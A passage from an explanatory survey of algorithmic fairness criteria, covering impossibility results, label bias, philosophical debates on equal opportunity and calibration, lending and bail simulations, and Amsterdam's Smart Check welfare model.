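A longer list of criteria still helps. The possible differences between the groups fill an ellipsoid, which is long in directions where people vary a lot and short where they vary little. The best list covers the longest axes first. After m criteria, the largest difference that can remain is half the length of the next axis. How fast this difference shrinks as criteria are added depends on the data. If the axis lengths are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, doubling the number of criteria roughly halves it, but no finite number brings it to zero.

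Matsui Smola and Smola measured what share of the squared difference actually remained on three datasets. With the best criteria, 10% remained after 12 checks on the Adult income data, two on COMPAS and 30 on a set of Californian census records. Because the difference is squared, 10% corresponds to about a third of the original difference.

The same reasoning gives a gradual version of the conflict between calibration and separation. If a calibrated score passes the m best checks for separation, its average distance from the outcome is at most 1/√(m + 1) divided by the gap in base rates. With the loan example's gap of 0.3, passing the 99 best checks guarantees an average distance of at most a third. This is weak, since giving everyone a score of one half guarantees an average distance of a half.

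### What the theorem shows

The theorem counts any difference in group averages as a possible unfairness, including differences that the model never uses. By this standard, a lender who gave out loans by a fair lottery would violate some criterion whenever the two groups of applicants had different features. On the Adult data, where the groups are men and women, the criterion that best detects the difference mostly follows hours worked, and on the other two datasets it mostly follows age. These are differences between the populations, and they would not make a lottery unfair. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge in an appendix that whether a difference matters depends on the application.

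A checklist can miss differences that matter. Suppose half of each group would repay and a lender gives everyone a score of 50%, which satisfies independence, separation and sufficiency. Suppose also that only group b has credit records and the lender ignores them. With a threshold of two thirds, the lender refuses people in group b whom it could easily have recognised as good borrowers. They have a legitimate complaint, like the good applicants whom the ZIP code lender refused, and the scores would violate multicalibration if the collection of subgroups included people with good records.

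The theorem therefore refutes a lender who argues that its model is fair in every respect because it has passed a list of tests, but not someone who has a reason to think that only certain comparisons matter. A philosopher who holds that fairness requires only calibration by group can accept the proof and reply that the extra criterion is not a criterion of fairness. For the same reason, the theorem probably does not explain why the debate has lasted sixty years, although Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that it does. The psychometricians of the 1970s disagreed about which criterion was right, and a complete list of criteria would not have settled that.

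The experiments suggest that auditors should look at the data before choosing what to check. On the Adult data, comparing the averages of individual features in column order took 34 comparisons to reduce the remainder to 10%, while starting with the feature that differed most took four. A single criterion built from the observed difference left less than 1%. An auditor who finds the largest difference this way still has to decide whether it gives anyone grounds for complaint.

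## What the formulas assume about outcomes, merit and justice

An auditor who finds a difference between two groups has to decide whether it is a ground for complaint, which depends partly on whether the data are right. Separation and sufficiency both compare predictions with the recorded outcome, Y, and institutions often record something other than what they care about.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate what a decision-maker would like to know from what it can measure. A college might want students with grit, for example, but it can only see their answers to a survey about grit. Because nobody can observe the real quality, any claim that a decision is fair relies on an assumption about it. They describe two such assumptions:

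- "What you see is what you get" holds that people who look similar in the data really are similar, apart from a small error.
- "We're all equal" holds that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the real quality, whatever the data show.

Each assumption supports a different kind of rule. If the data are accurate, a college can treat similar applicants alike by treating applicants with similar measurements alike. The total distortion is at most the sum of the measurement error and the distortion the rule adds, so if measured distances between people are off by at most 0.01 and the rule distorts them by at most another 0.02, the total is at most 0.03. If the groups are really equal, a rule that gives them nearly the same distribution of decisions does not discriminate, even when the data are distorted.

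Applying the rule for equal groups to groups that really differ gives members of the better-performing group worse decisions than less able members of the other group. Friedler and colleagues count this as discrimination.

"We're all equal" can also express a policy instead of a belief about facts. A college might accept that one group is less well prepared, blame the group's schools, and decide that the difference should not count in admissions. The mathematics is the same for the policy as for the belief, so a person can trust the data completely and still want equal selection rates.

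Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, apply these assumptions to the three families. They object to disparity amplification, their term for a gap in selection rates that is larger than the real gap between the groups. In the loan example, recorded repayment rates differ by 30 percentage points and selection rates differ by 18.

| Assumption about the recorded gap | Real gap | Is a gap of 18 points in selection rates too large? |
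|---|---|---|
| The groups are really equal | 0 points | Yes |
| Half the gap is distortion | 15 points | Yes |
| The data are accurate | 30 points | No |

The top row leads to demographic parity, since any gap in selection rates would be too large. The bottom row supports separation. With equal error rates, the gap in selection rates is never larger than the gap in base rates, so separation prevents amplification. Yeom and Tschantz think that neither extreme is likely to be true and propose a range of assumptions in between.

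They also show that equal predictive values do not prevent amplification. For example, the lottery rule in the section on sufficiency equalised both predictive values by accepting 91% of group a and 8% of group b. This is a good argument against requiring decisions to have equal predictive values, but a weaker one against requiring scores to be calibrated, because a calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate.

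Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, connects trust in the data with equal calibration. Yeom and Tschantz connect it with separation, and Friedler and colleagues connect it with treating similar people alike. Someone who trusts the data therefore has one less argument for demographic parity but still has at least three other criteria to choose from, and more evidence about the data would not settle that choice.

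### Arrests and health costs

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but their data record whether the police arrested a defendant again. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that the police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime, so arrests are probably a racially biased stand-in for crime.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups reoffend. The police catch 75% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other, and never arrest anyone by mistake. The records then show base rates of 30% and 20%. A tool that perfectly predicts arrests satisfies both separation and sufficiency on these records.

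| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| People the tool flags | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Flagged, of those who are arrested again | 100% | 100% |
| Flagged, of those who really reoffend | 75% | 50% |
| Really reoffend, of those not flagged | 10 of 70 (14%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |

Measured against actual crime, the tool violates both criteria. An auditor who has only the arrest records would find nothing wrong.

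A label can also mislead even when every entry in the records is correct. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

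The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a calibration test against the recorded outcome would have missed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Researchers could find the error because the health records also contained information about illness, and predicting a measure of health instead of cost reduced the bias. Courts have no comparable record of crimes that nobody reported or solved. A fairness constraint would be a poor substitute for a better label in the hospital case, but a better label may not exist for predicting crime.

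### Outcomes that nobody observes

Lenders learn about repayment only from people who got loans, and courts learn about reoffending only from people they release. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It affects some criteria more than others. The table shows what the lender in the loan example could work out from its own records.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 480 of 560 | 240 of 380 |
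| Positive predictive value | 86% | 63% |
| Refused applicants, outcome unknown | 440 | 620 |
| Possible true positive rate | 52% to 100% | 28% to 100% |
| Possible false positive rate | 15% to 100% | 18% to 100% |

The lender can calculate its selection rates and positive predictive values exactly. But its true positive rates depend on how many refused applicants would have repaid, which it cannot observe, so it cannot know that it satisfies separation in this example. In group b, the true positive rate is 100% if none of the refused applicants would have repaid, and 240/860, or 28%, if all of them would have.

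The lender could find out how many of the people it refuses would repay by lending to a random sample of them. If it chose 62 of the 620 people it would refuse in group b, about 6 would repay and 56 would default. Overall, the lender would lose as much as 106 repaid loans earn, assuming a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns. Because the sample is small, it could conclude only that the true positive rate was probably between 66% and 90%.

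If an earlier loan officer accepted people from group b only when they had exceptional references, a model trained only on those loans has no examples of applicants from that group with ordinary references. Its predictions for them have to be extrapolated from other borrowers, and auditors cannot check those predictions using data on past borrowers.

### Three views of equal opportunity

Better records would not end the disagreement. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that past and present discrimination has caused a difference in crime risk between Black and white Americans, and that this difference is larger than biased policing can explain. If so, an accurate prediction partly measures the effects of discrimination, and someone still has to decide whether the person being judged should bear the consequences.

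In *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas and colleagues distinguish three views of what equal opportunity requires.

| View | Aim | Who acts | Who pays | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | People with similar qualifications now have similar chances | The decision-maker | Nobody | Individual fairness |
| Middle | Differences in qualifications that come from past injustice count for less | The decision-maker, especially at turning points in life | The decision-maker, who may pass on the cost | Various, including equal error rates |
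| Broad | People of equal ability and ambition can be equally successful | The government, continuously | Taxpayers | Demographic parity |

Suppose two students have the same potential, but one went to a much better school and has better grades. On the narrow view, a college may prefer the student with better grades. On the middle view, it should take the schools into account. Texas does something like this by guaranteeing places at state universities to the top 10% of every high school's graduating class. On the broad view, the government should have given the students equally good schools, and the college would then have nothing to correct.

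The economist John Roemer describes this as a disagreement about when the competition starts. Few people think that a child competes fairly for a good primary school. The narrow view is more plausible for a senior job, because an applicant may have had twenty years to develop and demonstrate an ability.

Under all three views, people are rewarded for merit, but what counts as merit depends on what an institution wants. An employer looking for people who will accept low pay could satisfy the narrow view by treating applicants alike if they would accept equally low pay. Barocas and colleagues contrast merit with desert, which depends on what people have done to earn an opportunity. Women who plan to have children may be more likely to take leave, so an employer who values uninterrupted service would rank them lower, even though they may deserve the job as much as other applicants who made the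 same effort to prepare for it.

In the formulas, this argument concerns the choice of Y. If Y is "stays for five years", a model can satisfy separation and still disadvantage women who plan to have children, but the same predictions may violate separation if Y is "does the job well".

### Where the links to the criteria fail

The broad view only loosely resembles demographic parity. Both concern a proportional division of benefits, but the broad view is about people's whole lives, and equal treatment in one decision may not lead to equality later. Groups may also value the same thing differently. An advertisement can tell a wealthy person about something useful and tempt a poor person into an expensive payday loan, so showing it to equal shares of both groups does not benefit them equally.

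Equal error rates only partly match the middle view. They keep mistaken refusals from falling more heavily on a disadvantaged group, but Barocas and colleagues say that a gap in error rates does not by itself point to a particular remedy. Some remedies that fit the middle view do not correspond to any criterion. For example, an employer could predict a different measure of job performance that suits its purposes equally well, or look for an equally accurate model with smaller gaps between groups.

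The middle view also has no obvious limit. At its extreme, it could require a bank to imagine how an applicant would have fared if their ancestors had never been oppressed, and to lend the real applicant a sum they cannot repay. The view is easier to accept for employers, because they can teach missing skills, and for health insurers, because many people want them to ignore the cost of an existing illness.

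The table has no separate row for calibration. Barocas and colleagues think that a decision-maker needs a substantial reason to violate it, such as a belief that people should not be held responsible for some part of their risk. But they call calibration only a sanity check, because a very inaccurate model can be calibrated.

They conclude that none of the statistical criteria has a strong foundation in moral theory, and that the impossibility theorems reveal existing moral conflicts. The second point seems right. A college that ranks applicants by their present qualifications cannot also correct for the effects of bad schools, whether it uses a formula or a committee.

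### People, coins and rooms

Some philosophers doubt that most of the criteria measure unfairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven criteria and argues that fairness does not require ten of them, all except calibration by group.

His argument is a thought experiment. Every person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. A predictor uses the number on each label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above one half. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

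| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People and their labels | 12 with 0.75, 8 with 0.125 | 10 with 0.6, 10 with 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
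| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 88% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The predictor ignores the rooms and uses only the relevant information, and no other method can be expected to do better. Hedden considers it perfectly fair. If he is right, fairness cannot require any criterion that the predictor violates. The predictor satisfies calibration by group because the labels are accurate in both rooms.

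This example goes further than the impossibility theorems, which apply when base rates differ, because the two rooms have equal base rates. The criteria still fail because the coins' probabilities are distributed differently in each room, a problem called infra-marginality. Most of the coins in room A are easy to predict, while those in room B are close to even.

Hedden limits his conclusion. He thinks unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and a calibrated predictor can still be unfair for other reasons. He also separates predictions from their use. If an accurate risk score leads to unjust detention, the remedy may be to keep the score and change the bail rules, use different thresholds or pay reparations.

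Calibration within groups can conflict with ignoring group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. Predictions must then use the room to be calibrated for each group. Hedden would rather keep calibration than ignore group membership.

### Replies to the coin argument

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a coin's label describes that coin alone and could be established by tossing it a thousand times. A recidivism score, by contrast, has to come from the behaviour of other people, because a defendant cannot be released a thousand times. They argue that basing predictions on other people conflicts with a person's right to be treated as an individual, though other considerations can outweigh that right. Such predictions may therefore have to meet further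 conditions, such as equal error rates, to be fair.

Hedden partly answers this by also considering predictions of real behaviour, such as loan default, from any set of features. If someone sorts the borrowers into two rooms at random, the criteria can still fail, but the predictor does not wrong anyone for being in a particular room. This seems to show that even when predictions use data about other people, fairness does not require equal error rates for every possible pair of groups. It leaves open whether fairness requires them for races or sexes.

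The thought experiment leaves out whatever causes real groups to differ. If someone divided the 40 people into two rooms of 20 at random, the division in the table would come up about once in 138 billion attempts. Smaller violations would be common, and Hedden needs only one possible case. But large groups formed at random would nearly always have almost the same mix of coins, so when error rates differ greatly between thousands of Black and white defendants, something has caused the difference. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, affects people's features and behaviour.

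Several philosophers think those causes matter to fairness itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Gray Grant argues that reliable people in poor neighbourhoods often lack the features that predict repayment, so they have trouble showing that they differ from their neighbours. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness.

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a historically disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. The coin predictor passes because nobody could improve it and the people in room B have no history of disadvantage. This standard avoids Hedden's counterexample, but it isn't purely statistical, because an auditor would need to know how a group became disadvantaged and how much improving its predictions would worsen predictions for others.

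Others object to applying the word "fair" to predictions. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, argue that unfairness comes from the consequences of decisions. A bank can use the same estimate of repayment to grant a loan at one interest rate and refuse it at another, so the estimate alone doesn't show whether the bank treats people fairly. Hedden answers that beliefs can wrong people even when nobody acts on them, for example if someone assumes that a Black guest at a club is a member of staff. Both sides want to examine how institutions use predictions, which makes their disagreement less important in practice.

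A fair predictor can leave that question open, as Robert Long's position shows. Long argues that decision-makers should give equal weight to the harm that errors cause in every group, and use different thresholds when errors harm one group more than another. For example, a wrongly high bail amount may do more harm to a poor defendant than to a rich one. Hedden's argument is compatible with Long's view.

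The section on sufficiency described Hu's objection that everyone belongs to many groups. Hu extends it to the other criteria. The false positive rate among Black defendants was 45%, but a particular Black defendant also has a sex, an age and a criminal record, and the rates for those groups may be quite different. Anyone who uses one of these rates to show that the defendant was treated unfairly has to explain why that group is the right one. Hu also criticises the habit of using simplified cases with only two groups, which hide this problem.

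Benjamin Eva has proposed a criterion, base rate tracking, that the coin argument does not refute. It requires the groups' average scores to reflect their base rates. In both rooms, the average score and the base rate are one half. Any score calibrated by group satisfies this criterion, so Hedden's method could never refute it.

Eva reasons that treating two groups as equally risky seems unfair if one is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives airport screening as a counterexample. Airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers are much less likely than others to carry a weapon, and many people think this is fair because it ignores those differences.

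### Looking beyond the decision

Most of these arguments take an institution's decision as given and concern how to divide its benefits and mistakes. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes one version of this error as the framing trap, in which an engineer models only part of the system that is supposed to be fair, such as the algorithm but not the people who use it.

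In Kentucky, for example, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants after the state introduced a risk assessment for pretrial decisions. According to research cited in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025), this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient in response than judges in racially mixed urban areas. An audit of the scores alone would not have predicted this difference.

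Narayanan, who co-wrote *Fairness and Machine Learning*, thinks that comparisons between groups have come to dominate the field at the expense of other questions. He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed, or to using scores that defendants cannot understand or challenge.

In a study he cites that makes no racial comparisons, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for people with an extremely high risk of committing serious crime, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify such people. If they are right, equalising the tool's error rates would not make detention acceptable for either group.

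Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested a video interview program called Retorio, adding a bookshelf to the background greatly raised the score. A program that scored applicants only on their bookshelves could satisfy demographic parity without predicting job performance, as long as the groups had similar bookshelves.

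Employers also use such programs mainly to hire for low-paid work, such as retail and call centres, so poorer applicants bear the burden of performing for a machine. Narayanan points out that definitions of fairness usually cover a single system, and so miss a harm that comes from who has to face these systems at all.

Green calls the usual approach formal algorithmic fairness and proposes a substantive alternative with three steps. A perfect prediction of crime would satisfy both separation and sufficiency. But if discrimination has made crime more common in Black communities, courts that detained everyone with a high predicted risk would jail a larger share of Black defendants and punish those communities again.

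1. Ask whether the differences in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse.
2. If either is true, look for reforms that reduce the differences before the decision or the harm after it.
3. Ask whether an algorithm can help with those reforms, without assuming that it can.

For pretrial decisions, this could mean expanding education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which can reduce crime. It could also mean making a high risk score less harmful to the defendant. An algorithm might have a role in either kind of reform, but no longer the main one.

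Green describes this as an escape from the impossibility theorems, which is true only in the sense that the reforms can remove the conditions that make the conflict harmful. If base rates became equal, the criteria could be compatible, and if a bad score had no serious consequences, a violation would matter less. Until then, the theorems still apply, and judges have to decide cases before reforms such as better schools take effect.

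### The case for keeping the formulas

Green does not reject formal criteria. When differences between groups do not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision does not worsen one, the method returns to the usual questions about accuracy and equal treatment. Such cases may be a small share of high-stakes decisions, but many ordinary errors are technical, and engineers can fix them.

The criteria are also useful for finding problems. Narayanan notes that bias is easier to measure in one central automated system than in thousands of scattered human decisions. He credits public scrutiny with several changes, including Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased CV screener. ProPublica's figures on error rates drew public attention to risk scores in a way that a general argument about procedure probably would not have.

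Barocas and colleagues think statistical criteria have some moral content and can serve moral goals when institutions combine them with procedural protections. Narayanan's position is compatible with this, since he considers the metrics useful as diagnostics but opposes treating them as constraints that a model must satisfy.

The distinction makes sense for a lender who finds unequal error rates. A lender who treats the gap as a diagnostic would check the labels, collect better data and talk to rejected applicants. Under a constraint, the lender would instead adjust the thresholds until the gap disappears, which can hide a bad label instead of correcting it. But a regulator who relies only on diagnostics has to decide what happens when a company investigates a gap and does nothing. Narayanan would leave such questions to democratic politics, because experts cannot settle how much an institution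 should do to correct past injustice.

### Language models

All the criteria so far assume that someone can identify a group, a decision and usually an outcome. A language model that helps one person with a cover letter and another with homework has no fixed set of groups, decisions or outcomes. Its answers are text, there may be no later outcome to compare them with, and its users change from one application to the next.

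*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) examines whether existing approaches to fairness can be extended to large language models. It concludes that each approach either does not logically carry over or is infeasible in practice. Fairness through unawareness, for instance, would require engineers to remove information about sensitive attributes from huge amounts of text, in which names, dialects and stories constantly reveal those attributes. To apply group criteria, a developer would have to consider an enormous number of combinations of populations, uses and attributes.

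This is an argument against certifying a model as fair for every purpose, but an auditor can still test one use. If a bank uses a language model to approve or refuse loans, it has applicants, decisions and repayments, and the auditor can calculate the same rates as for any other lender. These rates would be little evidence of how fairly the same model writes references or answers medical questions, so Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating models in particular contexts.

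Independence is the easiest of the three families to adapt because it does not require anyone to define a correct outcome. An auditor can choose a feature of the answers and compare how often it appears for each group. Researchers made similar comparisons before language models became common. In a 2013 study cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Latanya Sweeney searched for people's first names and found that results about arrest records came up 25% more often for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones.

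Equal answers are not always right, however. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Angelina Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the American military draft, which applies to men but not women. An auditor might ask a model whether the draft applies to a certain person, change only the person's sex, and require the same answer. A model that passes this test has misstated the law in one of its two answers.

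Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of about 16,000 questions in eight scenarios to test whether models recognise when groups should be treated differently. They separate questions of fact, such as who is subject to the draft, from questions of value, such as whether calling Muslims terrorists is more harmful than calling girls terrorists. Correct information can fix a model's mistake about the draft, but somebody has to decide the right answer to a question of value. In tests of ten models, they found that existing methods for reducing bias can backfire, because a model that learns to ignore group differences may also ignore the ones that matter.

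## What happens when a criterion is applied

Methods for reducing bias can also backfire in lending, bail and welfare, where groups, decisions and outcomes are easier to define. Even when a method satisfies its fairness criterion, some people are denied loans or jailed who otherwise would not have been. Several studies estimate the size of these effects, and a few examine what happens afterwards.

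### Four ways to lend with the same credit scores

Barocas and colleagues compare four lending strategies on 2003 credit-score data published by the US Federal Reserve. The data cover 174,047 people, of whom 77% are white, 10% Black, 8% Hispanic and 5% Asian. For each racial group, the data include how many people had each score and how many of those fell seriously behind on a debt, for example by paying 90 days late. In the table, "repayers" are people who did not fall seriously behind. Barocas and colleagues again assume that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns.

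| Strategy | Thresholds | Who gets loans | Profit, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | The most profitable one for each group | Asian repayers are twice as likely to get a loan as Black repayers | 100% |
| Single threshold | The most profitable one for everyone | Black repayers are much less likely to get a loan than white or Asian repayers | 99% |
| Separation | Set to equalise true and false positive rates | Repayers have the same chance in every group, and so do defaulters | 80% |
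| Independence | Set to equalise selection rates | Black defaulters are more than three times as likely to get a loan as Asian defaulters | 70% |

The profit figures come from the original 2016 analysis, which assumed that a bad loan costs about 4.6 times what a good one earns. Barocas and colleagues omit the figures because any such cost is arbitrary, but they report the same ranking.

A single threshold is almost as profitable as separate thresholds for each group because people with the same score default at similar rates whatever their race. Separation reduces profit more because the score predicts less well for some groups, and the lender must treat every group as if the score worked that badly for it. People who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan, whatever their group. Equal opportunity, which equalises only the true positive rate, avoids most of this problem and keeps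 93% of the profit.

These losses may be overestimated. The data contain only totals for each group, so the analysis could move the thresholds but not train a new score with a criterion in mind. The outcome is also a poor match for a lending decision, because it covers every debt a person has. In the original analysis, people with an 18% chance of falling behind on some account had only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. The ranking is therefore more informative than the percentages, but it reflects only the lender's profit.

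### Public safety in Broward County

In bail decisions, the harm from applying a criterion falls on defendants and on victims of crime. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* estimates this harm for 3,377 Black and white defendants from the COMPAS data. The study used a new risk model, trained without race, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. It compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. The benchmark was a single threshold, which detains the riskiest 30%. The estimates are averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

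| Criterion | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Each rule would detain 300 out of 1,000 defendants. Equalizing detention rates across groups would mean detaining 51 lower-risk people and releasing 51 higher-risk people in their place.

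A court that uses the single threshold detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not arrested for a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The court accepts these gaps to prevent some violent crime.

The estimates count arrests, which may not reflect crime equally well in both groups. "Lower-risk" includes people just below the threshold, so some of the exchanges are between people with very similar risks. The 4% figure depends on treating prior convictions as the only legitimate reason to detain one group more often. The estimates also hold the number of people in jail fixed and include only immediate effects. If a court offered released defendants more support, or if detention made people more likely to offend later, the effects of each criterion could be quite different.

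### When equal selection lowers later scores

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model how lending decisions change borrowers' credit scores over one step. A borrower who repays gains points, and one who defaults loses points. A loan can therefore harm the person who gets it, and a criterion that gives a disadvantaged group more loans can lower that group's average score.

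The change in a group's average score is

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the fraction of people with that score who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the average change in score among borrowers who start at x. The sum covers all scores. People who are refused a loan keep the same score.

If the lender accepts the lowest-risk applicants first, a group's average score rises at low selection rates because nearly all the borrowers repay. As the rate increases, the lender lends to riskier people, and the gain shrinks and eventually becomes a loss. Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. They distinguish active harm, where the average falls below its starting point, from relative harm, where it ends up lower than it would have under a profit-maximising lender.

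The three-valued score from the section on separation illustrates this. In group b, 110 of 1,000 people have a 90% chance of repaying, 280 have a 50% chance and 610 have a 10% chance. A default again costs the lender twice what a repaid loan earns. Suppose that repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 75. On average, a loan then raises the credit score by 37.5 points for someone with a 90% chance of repaying, but lowers it by 12.5 points for someone with a 50% chance and by 62.5 points for someone with a 10% chance.

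| Lender's rule | Loans per 1,000 people in group b | Change in group b's average credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 110 | +4.1 |
| Equal opportunity | 362 | +1.0 |
| Equal selection rates, groups of equal size | 390 | +0.6 |
| Equal selection rates, group a three times as large | 500 | −6.3 |

The relative size of the groups matters because the lender chooses the common selection rate that earns the most overall. Without any constraint, it would accept 50% of group a. In this example, if group b makes up less than 29% of applicants, the lender keeps that rate for both groups and takes losses on group b.

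Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Equal selection rates cause active harm under two conditions:

- The selection rate that the lender would choose for the advantaged group would lower the disadvantaged group's average score.
- The disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population.

The second condition is plausible in practice, since Black people make up only about a tenth of the Federal Reserve data.

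In this model, a lender that maximises profit never causes active harm if every profitable loan also raises the borrower's expected score. Liu and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for lending, because a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. But such a lender may refuse people who would benefit from a loan, and a fairness criterion can then help. If a default in the example lowered a borrower's score by only 40 points, giving group b 390 loans instead of 110 would raise its average score by 5.9 points instead of 4.5.

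Equal opportunity avoids active harm in the example but can cause it in other cases. It can even give a disadvantaged group fewer loans than profit maximisation would. This happens when the group has a low selection rate but its repayers are easy to identify, so the lender already accepts a larger share of them than of the other group's repayers. Liu and colleagues conclude that no criterion is always better for the disadvantaged group. Their simulations with credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory.

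Errors in the scores can strengthen the case for a fairness criterion. If a bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay, it lends too little to that group, so a criterion that increases lending there is more likely to help.

If a regulator knew how loans affect borrowers, it could find the best policy without a fairness criterion. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting the lender's loss of profit. But this requires a good estimate of Δ(x), and the best policy can change if refusals also harm applicants, for example by forcing them to borrow at worse rates. Other one-step models in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) track different consequences, such as a group's later qualifications or how many of its members remain customers.

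### Eight tests of post-processing

Post-processing changes the thresholds after training and is easy to apply because it works with any existing model. In September 2026, Narla published eight tests of one widely available version on data about crime, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health and education. The tests use seven independent sources, because two use the same law-school data. Each test compares the gap in selection rates between the most and least favoured groups before and after applying a constraint meant to equalise those rates. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

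| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam, logistic regression | 32.9 | 1.0 | 14.8 |
| Passing the bar exam, random forest | 33.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 85.7 | 57.1 | None |
| Student performance in maths, random forest | 23.5 | 36.3 | 7.6 |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 | Not measured |

The constraint reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points. Narla recommends measuring the gap before deciding whether to apply a constraint.

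The failures at large gaps seem to come mostly from how the study measured gaps and chose thresholds. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a few people could determine the largest gap. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the constraint succeeded in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure was the student model in the table, for which Narla had chosen thresholds on the same records used to train it. When the thresholds were chosen on separate records, the model's gap fell to 0.7 points.

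Three failures in four cases are weak evidence that adjusting a model with a small gap does harm. The four cases come from only two datasets, and the largest increase was about 2 points. In one of the failures, the gap grew from 1.8 to 1.9 points, and random variation can easily widen a gap that starts near zero. The other two failures are from the farm-loan data, where the groups are types of business, such as partnerships and corporations. It is still sensible not to adjust a model that has almost no gap.

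In the consumer-loan data, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. With the constraint, the rates were nearly equal, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%. Only 20% of all borrowers actually defaulted. A lender that used these predictions to refuse loans would have refused poor and rich borrowers at nearly the same rate, but far more of both than before.

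The constraint may not have caused all of this. The software also switched to thresholds that give equal weight to accuracy among defaulters and accuracy among repayers, and Narla did not test that change separately. For the same reason, the accuracy losses in the table show the effect of using this software in its usual way, not the effect of equal selection rates alone.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

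Between 2021 and 2023, Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check, which was meant to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more invalid applications and avoid bias. It gave its code and summary results to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which published its analysis in 2025 as *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model used 15 features, which did not include an applicant's sex or ethnic background.

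The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It reasoned that an unnecessary investigation does harm, so this burden should fall evenly on all groups. The original model produced these figures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants (false positive share) | 14% | 18% |
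| Wrongly flagged, of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants.

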